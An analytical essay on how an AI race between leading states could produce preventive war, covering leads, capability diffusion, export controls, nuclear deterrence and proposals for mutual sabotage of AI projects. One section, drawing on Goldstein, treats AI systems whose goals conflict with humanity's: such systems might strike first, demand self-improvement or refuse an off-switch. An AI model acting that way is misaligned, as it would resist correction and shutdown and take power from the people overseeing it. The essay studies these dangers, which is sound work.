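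This assumes the laggard sees the leap. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a lot of automation could happen without outsiders noticing. A government might not even know how far its own country's developers had progressed.

### When the explosion runs out

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to level off eventually, for example because the hardware reaches its limits or training data runs short. Leveling off could turn a lead that seemed permanent into a temporary one, even if the laggard never stole anything.

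Suppose AI capability doubles every four months until an explosion begins, then every month for six months, and then stops improving. The leader has a four-month lead, so the laggard's explosion begins four months later and ends at the same level.

| Months since the leader's explosion began | Leader's capability | Laggard's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
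| 6 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The ratio of the leader's capability to the laggard's grows from 2 to 16 in four months, and the leader's advantage disappears within another six. If a ratio of 16 makes a military difference quickly enough, the laggard has a reason to attack around the start, and the leader has a reason to attack around the sixth month, when its advantage is about to shrink. This all takes less than a year, so each government would have little time to work out which position it was in.

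The lead would last longer if the two explosions ended at different levels. Ord leaves this possibility open because some of the limits depend on each side's starting hardware, data and AI system. A leader might also use its few months of superiority to achieve lock-in. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect an early advantage to compound into a durable lead once AI models help build their successors. If governments believe this too, they will treat the start of an explosion as the point that decides the race, however the explosion later unfolds.

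### Sudden jumps between AI and humanity

In Goldstein's paper, AI is the side gaining power and humanity is the side losing it. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can plan strategically and have about as much power as people do. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

Goldstein expects power to shift towards AI for three reasons. AI improves fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, it sometimes gains new abilities suddenly, and it may come to improve itself. He especially worries about the sudden gains because they leave no room for the step-by-step bargaining that a gradual shift allows. He also cites Levy's observation that leaders of a declining state treat the speed of a shift as a sign of how far it will go. A fast shift leaves them less time to rearm, find allies or reach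 a settlement. Humanity would then have a motive to attack preventively, and AI systems that foresaw this might strike first.

Test scores can jump suddenly even when an AI's abilities improve steadily. If a task has ten steps and a test gives credit only for completing all of them, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. But some attacks work the same way. A break-in that requires ten successful steps usually fails until every step is reliable, so gradual improvement could still abruptly change what AI can do to an opponent.

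Humans and AI systems would also find it hard to agree on their relative strength. They have never fought a war against each other, and Goldstein suspects that many people would refuse to believe that AI could be more than an obedient tool. If those people were certain of winning, they would have no reason to offer a compromise.

Some of the most important bargains would themselves change the balance of power. AI systems might demand the right to improve themselves, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because allowing even limited improvement would shift some power to them. This is too pessimistic if improvement is gradual. In the earlier worked example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in the stronger side's chance of winning left plenty of room for a deal, and humanity could ask for something in return. But each step would put AI systems in a better position to demand the next, and if abilities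 emerge suddenly, nobody could be sure in advance how large that next step would be.

An off-switch creates the same problem in reverse. AI systems that accepted one would give up their means of resisting and would then have to trust people not to switch them off.

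## How the spread of AI capability changes how long a lead lasts

A breakthrough keeps the leader ahead only until others can match it. The length of the lead depends on how quickly the breakthrough spreads, and some parts of AI capability spread much faster than others.

### Ideas, models and the means to use them

Ideas and algorithms spread easily because a competent researcher can try a new training method within days of reading about it. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. It can spread in a single copy, but only if its owner releases it or somebody steals it. The ability to deploy AI at scale in an economy or an army spreads slowest because it requires data centres, electricity, chip factories and organisations that have learned to use the technology.

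The atomic bomb spread in a similar way. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. But the Soviet Union had no reactor that could make plutonium in quantity until 1948. In 1950, a year after its first test, it had about five bombs and the United States had about 300.

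The chance of winning a war probably depends more on deployment than on having the best model. A laggard with the leader's exact model but a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind the United States unless something changes, limited mainly by how much computing power they have for adapting and running AI. A theft could therefore end the leader's advantage in models at once but leave much of its military advantage in place. The exception is any task for which a few copies are enough, such as finding a serious flaw in a rival's software.

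### How capability spreads

Publication spreads ideas, but even developers who keep their methods secret have to show what their products do in order to sell them, and this shows rivals what is possible. The commentator scaling01 (2026) suggests in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that catching up is easier than leading partly because the leader has already shown which direction to take.

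Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the finished systems, and nobody can take them back. At present this helps other countries more than it helps China, because the most capable models have been closed and leading open ones, such as GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies.

A laggard can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps.

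Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder suggests that the gap exists because Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a rival can't collect the answers. Moonshot may instead have put less work into cyber abilities. But if The Decoder is right, developers can slow the spread of the abilities that matter most in a conflict by refusing to sell them.

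Theft gives the laggard a complete model without the cost of training it. Brundage thinks the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers. But even perfect security would not stop the laggard from making the same discoveries itself. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, attributes China's progress partly to growing expertise and to its researchers' skill at getting models to run well on Chinese hardware.

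Physical equipment is much harder to copy. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Organisations also change slowly. An army that receives a better AI system still has to retrain its officers, rewrite its plans and choose which decisions to trust to the system.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than it. The test is lenient because an open model only has to come out ahead in 5% of statistical re-runs of the scores. If the open model's score must be strictly higher, the estimated lag is six months.

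The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Four months is probably also too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. The analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

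For cyber abilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it ran fewer such tests, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

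Estimates of the gap between the United States and China are a little longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by between four and 14. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only two. CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI is part of the American government, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public.

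Other reports disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. In October 2026 Lea reported that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. A 3% difference in scores can't be converted directly into months, and only three of the top 15 models on that ranking were Chinese. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

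The best current estimate of the lead is probably about seven months. That estimate is for publicly released models, and the gap in the ability to deploy them could be much larger.

### Why a measured lag may not hold during an explosion

Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level. A laggard deciding whether to fight needs to know how long it will take to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The two gaps are equal if both sides advance at the same steady pace, but not if the leader speeds up first.

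Suppose both sides' scores rise by 14 points a year and the laggard is seven months behind. An intelligence explosion then makes the leader's score rise four times as fast, while the laggard's pace stays the same. Three months later, the laggard would need 16 months to reach the leader's current level. But the backward-looking gap would remain seven months until seven months after the explosion began, because until then the laggard would still be reaching levels that the leader passed before the explosion.

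A mild version of this difference may already exist. In July 2026 scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind, but forecast that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nine to 11 months after its April release. These forecasts extend past trends and could easily be wrong. AISI also warns that its own figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

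Distillation and open models would probably help the laggard less during an explosion, since it can't learn from a system the leader keeps to itself. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, perhaps in an earlier version, about six weeks before its release. A model kept private for six weeks is about 1.3 times as capable as the one it replaces if capability doubles every four months, and about 2.6 times as capable if it doubles every month.

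A laggard could shorten the lead by stealing the leader's newest model in the middle of an intelligence explosion and using it to start its own. But if it had only a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so it might fall behind again. Theft would therefore make the length of a lead much harder to predict.

### Export controls and secrecy

Export controls can prolong a lead peacefully by keeping chips and chipmaking machines from the side that is behind, while secrecy and better security protect ideas and models.

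It is unclear how well export controls work. Lea thinks China's gains raise questions about their usefulness, while Ahmed counts the controls among the reasons China may fall further behind. Both could be right, because a chip shortage may not stop a country that is behind from building one excellent model but may stop it from running millions of copies. Tests of individual models would not measure how many copies a country can run. Companies may also be getting around the controls, since Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

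If the controls work, they reduce the leader's motive to strike, because it has less reason to fear that the laggard will catch up. Their effect on the laggard depends on the size of the lead. In the earlier example, the laggard could safely wait out a temporary lead that peaked at 0.75, but not a permanent lead of that size under a greedy leader. Controls that make such a lead permanent can therefore give the laggard a reason to fight.

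If the leader's chance reaches 0.9, the laggard has a reason to fight whether or not the lead will last. Making the lead permanent even helps the laggard a little, because the leader no longer has a reason to attack at its peak.

Restrictions can also create a deadline. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil. Japanese leaders expected their reserves to run out within about two years, and they went to war that December while they still had fuel. But chips, unlike oil, aren't consumed by use, so a laggard that can't buy new ones loses ground more slowly. It also has time to develop its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the leader loses both its advantage and its ability to threaten further restrictions.

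Secrecy makes it harder for the laggard to copy the leader, but also harder for the laggard to tell how large the lead is. A small lead may then frighten the laggard as much as a large one would.

### Four combinations of takeoff and diffusion

A simple example shows how the speed of takeoff, meaning the leader's progress, combines with the speed of diffusion. Suppose AI progress consists of four steps. The leader's chance of winning is 0.5 when the two sides are level and rises by 0.1 for each step it is ahead. In a fast takeoff, the leader completes all four steps in a year, and in a slow takeoff it completes one a year. With fast diffusion, the laggard completes each step a year after the leader, and with slow diffusion it never does.

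As before, δ is 0.9, the lifetime prize is 10 and war subtracts 1.2 from each side's payoff. The table compares the value of war with the value of the best possible peace, for the laggard in year 1 and for the leader when its lead is complete or about to end.

| Takeoff and diffusion | Leader's chance of winning | Laggard: war, best peace | Leader: war, best peace | Who has a motive to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
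| Fast takeoff, slow diffusion | 0.5, then 0.9 for good | 3.8, 2.98 | 7.8, 10 | The laggard, before the takeoff |
| Fast takeoff, fast diffusion | 0.5, 0.9 for a year, then 0.5 | 3.8, 0.82 | 7.8, 6.58 | The laggard before the takeoff, the leader at its peak |
| Slow takeoff, slow diffusion | Rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over four years | 3.8, 4.88 | 7.8, 10 | Neither, if the leader is generous |
| Slow takeoff, fast diffusion | 0.5, 0.6 for four years, then 0.5 | 3.8, 5.68 | 4.8, 6.58 | Neither, if both make concessions |

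When AI capability spreads quickly, a fast takeoff becomes more dangerous, because the leader gains a motive to strike that the laggard can foresee. But quick spread makes a slow takeoff safer, because the laggard copies each advance before the next one can add to the lead.

In both slow takeoffs, peace still depends on the leader's restraint. If the leader gives up the first year's prize but then takes as much as it can, the laggard can expect only 3.52 from peace in either case, so it does better to fight. With greater patience (δ = 0.98), no deal was possible in the earlier example of a four-year rise, but one is possible if diffusion is fast. The best peace is then worth about 26 to the laggard, compared with 19 from fighting.

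Whether diffusion counts as fast depends on the speed of the takeoff. If the leader moves through the four steps at a steady pace in one year and the laggard follows the same path seven months later, the leader is never more than about two and a third steps ahead, and its chance of winning peaks at 0.73. With a nine-month delay, the leader gets three steps ahead and its chance peaks at 0.8.

With these costs, a deal can stop the leader from attacking at 0.73 but not at 0.8. At 0.8, the laggard would see the attack coming and strike first. Lengthening the lag from seven months, about today's average, to the nine that Ahmed mentions would therefore give both sides a motive for war. The steps are invented, so the cut-off could be anywhere. Still, controls that lengthen a lead without making it permanent can make war more likely.

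### When the two sides expect different things

In these examples, both sides agree about how long the lead will last, but even experts in the same country disagree. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the United States was six to nine months ahead, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that China had largely closed the gap, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Kimi K3 appeared the next month and beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. A week later, the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI put Kimi K3 far behind on cyber tasks.

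The two sides may also focus on different evidence. American officials may see Chinese models catching up on public tests and conclude that their lead is ending. Chinese officials may look at their shortage of chips and the American models they can't use, and conclude that the American lead is about to become permanent.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war is now 0.6, so war is worth 4.8 to the leader and 2.8 to the laggard. The leader thinks its chance will fall back to 0.5 next year, while the laggard thinks the leader's chance will rise to 0.78. Both expect that from next year on they will divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning.

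The leader expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the later years, so it needs at least 0.3 of this year's prize to prefer peace. The laggard expects 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 from them, so it needs at least 0.82. Together they need 1.12, which is more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. If the leader gets 0.25 and the laggard 0.75, for example, both would rather fight.

A deal would be possible if they agreed on either forecast. If both expected 0.5, the laggard would willingly give the leader its 0.3, and if both expected 0.78, the leader could easily give the laggard its 0.82. The opposite disagreement would be harmless, because a leader that expected its lead to last and a laggard that expected to catch up soon would both be happy to wait. Optimism about the future helps to keep the peace, even though being optimistic about winning a war today makes a deal harder.

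This kind of disagreement supports Sarah Kreps's warning about a long, ambiguous period before AGI. In her essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't easily see progress in data, private code and computing clusters. She blames similar uncertainty for the US-Soviet crises from 1945 to 1962, although the nuclear balance was also shifting then.

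The faster, more open race she favours would let governments track each other's test results, computing power and energy use. She also thinks AGI could help prevent crises by forecasting how a rival would react to a sanction or a blockade.

Better information would make a deal possible in the last example, but it would not help a laggard that correctly expects its rival to gain a lasting, decisive lead. Reaching AGI sooner shortens the period in which governments can misjudge each other, whereas a fast takeoff once AGI is close produces a larger shift in power before diffusion can limit it. A race to reach AGI sooner might well cause a fast takeoff.

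Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short even if nobody rushes.

She also assumes that governments can see a fair amount of each other's progress, though she admits that a state that opens up may lose out if its rival stays secretive. She expects a state betting on a temporary advantage to resist openness, and a leader that expects rivals to catch up is in that position. She counts open models as a form of transparency, but releasing a model also shortens the lead by giving rivals its capabilities. Publishing test results would show rivals how large the lead is without giving them the model.

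## What a strike would cost and what it could achieve

Even a laggard that knows exactly how far it is about to fall behind has no reason to attack if it would lose more by attacking than it could save. In the worked example, each side loses 12% of the lifetime prize in a war. Two nuclear powers could lose far more in a war with each other.

### How large losses make room for a deal

Suppose that war would cost each side 2.5, or 25% of the prize, and that nothing else in the example changes. The threshold in Powell's test rises from 0.228 to 0.1 × (2.5 + 0.9 × 2.5) = 0.475. The largest possible shift raises the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. This is below the threshold, so there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, however large the lead. The same is true whenever war would cost each side more than about 21% of the prize.

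The leader also loses its motive to strike at the peak of a temporary lead. Even if it is certain to win this year and has only an even chance next year, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which is below 0.475.

But the two sides may not reach the deal. The table shows a laggard whose rival will be certain to win from next year on. As before, the laggard receives all of this year's prize if it keeps the peace.

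| Cost of war to each side | Laggard's value of war now | Peace with a generous leader | Peace if the leader sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of the prize | 3.8 | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 4.60 | 1.00 |
| 60% | −1.0 | 6.40 | 1.00 |

If fighting has costs between 21% and 40%, whether the laggard prefers peace depends on how much restraint it expects from the leader. At 25%, for example, the laggard should fight if it expects the leader to take everything it can. Above 40%, it prefers peace with even the greediest leader.

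The losses also have to fall on the leader. If the leader's AI protected it so well that it would lose nothing in a war after the shift, no deal would be possible once its chance of winning was about to rise above 0.83, even if the laggard would still lose 25%.

### What nuclear weapons protect

Nuclear weapons make war more destructive, and they also limit what a leader can take from a laggard, even if the laggard's forces are much weaker. Fearon explains this limit in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. A state once had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a state with nuclear weapons can destroy them without winning a battle.

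Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, it would be almost helpless against a great power determined to invade, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure. The United States, despite its enormous military advantage, has not been able to make the North Korean government give them up. Fearon concludes that even if AGI made a country vastly richer, the country would gain little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

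A laggard that could hold on to enough of the prize by threatening nuclear retaliation would not need the promise that a leader with a decisive lead cannot credibly make. In the worked example, the leader had to promise the laggard about 31% of the prize in every later year to make peace as good as war, so the laggard would have to hold on to that much. If each side would lose 25% of the prize by going to war, 17% would be enough.

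The threat works only for things the laggard could plausibly risk a nuclear war to keep. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize less important territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed laggard may therefore be confident that it will survive and still expect to lose much of its influence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance". Their examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. What they call a "strategic monopoly" would go further, overturning the nuclear balance and leaving rivals at the leader's mercy. Fearon argues that a nuclear state facing only subnuclear dominance could resist coercion over its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war.

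### Could AI remove the threat of retaliation?

To escape that risk, a leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them would be 37%. With a 99.9% chance for each target, it would be 90%, leaving a one-in-ten chance that at least one weapon survives.

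The attacker would also have to trust these figures without having tested the whole operation. Fearon considers this a serious obstacle, because simulations depend on assumptions that nobody can check against a real nuclear war. A cyberattack on the rival's communications would probably disable its forces only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy those forces or overthrow the rival's government.

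A perfect defence looks even harder to achieve. The rival could build more missiles, add decoys, make flight paths unpredictable or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia's concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to its work on a long-range nuclear torpedo, which no missile shield could stop.

Fearon's argument relies on limits that he thinks intelligence cannot overcome. For example, no computer can predict a coin toss made in private, so a commander who chooses between plans at random will remain unpredictable. He makes an exception for highly effective mind control, against which he sees no defence, but he considers it fanciful.

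Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since we cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger. They also cite the suggestion that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

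This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's limits as certain. It is a weaker reason to think a leader would attack, because a government that could not understand how its AI's plan worked would have to risk its cities on the AI being right. The laggard needs less certainty to have a reason to strike, because it only has to believe that the leader might come to think a disarming strike would work.

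Fearon also considers smaller improvements in the leader's ability to strike first. He expects the laggard to respond by protecting its forces better, which can work but may be expensive and create new dangers. The outcome depends partly on timing. If the leader's advantage comes from software and the laggard has to build a new submarine in response, the laggard could be unusually vulnerable for several years. If the leader also has to build new sensors and missiles, the laggard has more time to respond.

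### A contest in accepting risk

If two equally strong sides would each suffer losses equal to 60% of the prize's value in a war, war is worth −1 to each. Each would rather give up the whole prize than fight, and the bargaining model no longer shows which will give in.

Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if its forces are weaker.

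A simple calculation shows how this works. If a side values the thing in dispute at V and would lose D in a nuclear war, it should accept a risk of war up to

**V/(V + D).**

Suppose each side would lose 40 units of value in a nuclear war. The laggard is defending its independence, which it values at 10 units, so it should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 10/50, or 20%. The leader would gain only 2 units by dominating the laggard, so it should accept a risk of no more than 2/42, or about 5%. Because the leader should accept less risk, it backs down first, however good its drones are.

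But a partial defence could change this result. If AI reduced the leader's expected loss from 40 to 8, the leader should accept a risk of up to 2/10, or 20%, the same as the laggard. The leader does not need a perfect defence to gain bargaining power, although it would still be risking its own cities.

The calculation also shows how such a contest could end in disaster, since both sides may raise the risk, each believing the other will stop first. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and that the greater danger is a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

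### When the fear is mistaken

Rendall and colleagues disagree with Fearon about superintelligence, but their views are closer on this point. They argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might also hand launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated nuclear retaliation. Such a system would leave people less time to discover that an alarm was false.

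In his essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the defence analyst Karl Mueller argues that the actual speed of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe and expect.

Beliefs about what an attacker would lose matter just as much. Mueller thinks the nuclear and conventional forces of the United States and China would do a lot to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. But he is sure that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and that nobody can know the exact threshold in advance. An attacker that expects to stay below it or go undetected may ignore most of the losses that make a deal possible.

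Mueller advises the leading side not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that governments have little control over such exaggeration, because AI companies can attract investment by making dramatic claims. Those claims might therefore frighten a rival that the government is trying to reassure.

### Attacks that only buy time

An attack on an AI programme may delay it without settling the wider dispute. The delay puts the laggard ahead only if it is longer than the leader's lead. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead. If an attack stops its progress for four months, it is still three months ahead when it resumes. If the attack stops it for twelve months, the laggard is five months ahead by then.

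This assumes the laggard can keep advancing on its own. If it relies on copying the leader's models or published research, stopping the leader will slow the laggard too. Retaliation also reduces the benefit. If the leader's counterattack sets the laggard back six months, the net delay is six months and the leader stays one month ahead.

The required delay can grow very quickly in an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, the laggard began seven months behind. Three months into the explosion, it needed 16 months to reach the level the leader had by then, so an attack at that point would have to stop the leader for more than 16 months to put the laggard ahead. If a laggard waits for proof that the explosion has begun, it may be too late for any limited attack to help it.

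The value of a delay also depends on whether the lead would last. Suppose the leader will make a breakthrough at the start of year 2 and the laggard will match it two years later. Before either breakthrough, the two sides split the prize equally. If the lead lasts, whoever makes the breakthrough first takes the whole prize from then on. If it fades, the first side takes the whole prize only until the other catches up, and then they split it equally again. The table shows the laggard's payoff from year 1 onwards, before subtracting the cost of an attack.

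| Delay to the leader | If the first lead lasts | If the first lead fades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 4.15 |
| One year | 0.95 | 4.60 |
| Two years | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Three years | 8.65 | 5.36 |

If the prize is worth 10, a one-year delay gains the laggard only 0.45, whether or not the first lead lasts, because the leader still gets there first. A three-year delay gains the laggard more than 8 if the first lead lasts, but only about 1.2 if the lead would have faded anyway. With a fading lead, an attack would barely be worthwhile if the laggard lost the equivalent of 12% of the prize by carrying it out.

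The risk of escalation makes short delays even less attractive. Suppose an attack might lead to a general war in which the laggard would lose as much as the whole lifetime prize is worth. The laggard should then accept no more than a 4.5% risk of such a war to gain a year's delay worth 0.45.

The 8.65 in the last row is probably too high because it leaves out any later attack by the other side. Once the laggard has moved ahead, its rival has the same reason to strike that the laggard had, and many more attacks may follow.

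The leader can use the same kind of attack to prolong a lead that is about to end. An extra year of control is also worth 0.45 to the leader. If that year gave it enough time for lock-in, the attack would be worth 4.5, ten times as much. A leader that thinks it is close to lock-in therefore has much more reason to sabotage a rival than one that only wants to keep its advantage for longer.

The spread of AI technology gives the lagging side an alternative to attacking. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and use it better. An attack would then damage research they hoped to benefit from.

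### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by discouraging states from trying to dominate. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

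Rivals may have two reasons to interfere with a state that is building superintelligence. The state might use it to dominate them, or it might lose control of it. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons addresses only the first danger, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. The second danger would give a laggard reason to interfere even if its nuclear forces were perfectly safe and it trusted the leader's government. A short delay could then be useful even if it didn't change who was ahead, provided it gave researchers time to make the system safer.

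The proposed responses begin with spying and covert sabotage. If those fail, states could move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary, because a large AI project is hard to protect against quieter interference. Moving it underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

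In the bargaining model, reliable, low-cost sabotage would give the laggard an alternative to war. If the laggard can stop the leader's breakthrough every year at a cost of k per year, and the two sides keep splitting the prize equally, the laggard can expect 5 − 10k. That is better than the 3.8 it can expect from war as long as k is below 0.12. The leader would then be spending money on a project that never succeeded, so it might give up trying to dominate.

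Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such a standoff would need careful management. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to different actions, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. They propose building data centres far from cities, discouraging states from fortifying them, and using inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

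### Would the threat of sabotage work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sets out objections he first made with Iskander Rehman and Mueller. They do not think the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that a leading country that expected sabotage might race to finish before the attack.

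Hendrycks and colleagues can answer the first objection by pointing to quieter methods, but these may not cause a long enough delay. Mueller notes that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also have limited effects. A leader seven months ahead would keep most of its lead after a disruption of a few weeks. The laggard may therefore not dare to make an attack strong enough to change the outcome, because such an attack could start a war.

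Oscar Delaney tries to estimate the overall chance that the threat would work. He and Peter Wildeford had argued in an earlier article that mutual sabotage probably would not. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers an American lead and divides the argument into three claims:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70% likely).
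- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of success. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China makes damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. That is the most dangerous outcome, and it is not much less likely than success. The figures are one researcher's judgements, so the comparison between the two outcomes is more useful than the exact percentages.

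Delaney's six-month test is also too weak to show that an attack would change who wins. If the United States is seven months ahead, a six-month delay would still leave it one month ahead. The attack would then have to work by persuading the American government to stop.

Another difficulty is that nobody can say exactly when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear launch is a clear event, but a developer can add computing power gradually and never give its rival an obvious reason to act. Delaney collects replies to this objection, partly from an article in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics. One is that a limit can deter even when it is unclear, as with Russia, which does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft. Another is that a rival could start with minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took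 the matter and leave time to negotiate.

These replies work best if AI progress is slow. In a fast takeoff, a government might have only weeks to go from a warning to an effective attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and that a misreading could start a war. An inspection would reassure a rival only if it covered everything the rival was worried about.

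Mazarr also rejects the comparison with the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace depended on second-strike capability, which meant that neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas the proposed regime would require both sides to be permanently ready to attack first. This is a strong objection to relying on sabotage for stability, but it does not show that a frightened laggard would refrain from sabotage.

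Mazarr thinks a sudden bid for dominance is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that gives one side complete superiority. He also reports that neither government currently seems to expect a sudden defeat. The earlier results on slow shifts suggest that gradual progress is only partly reassuring, since a patient laggard may foresee where it will lead. But the laggard would also have more time to copy the leader or improve its defences before resorting to force.

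### Making an attack less useful

Other analysts at RAND would rather make AI programmes hard to disrupt. In their "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry better able to withstand attacks and develop ways to counter the military abilities that rivals gain from AI. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster whichever side is ahead, partly by adapting ideas that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

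The first part reduces the delay that an attack can cause. Suppose a laggard is seven months behind and could stop the leader for twelve months by destroying a few essential facilities. If the leader can recover in two months by using spare capacity elsewhere, it stays ahead despite the attack. Mazarr recommends similar measures, including dispersing facilities and adding redundancy, alongside mutual promises of restraint.

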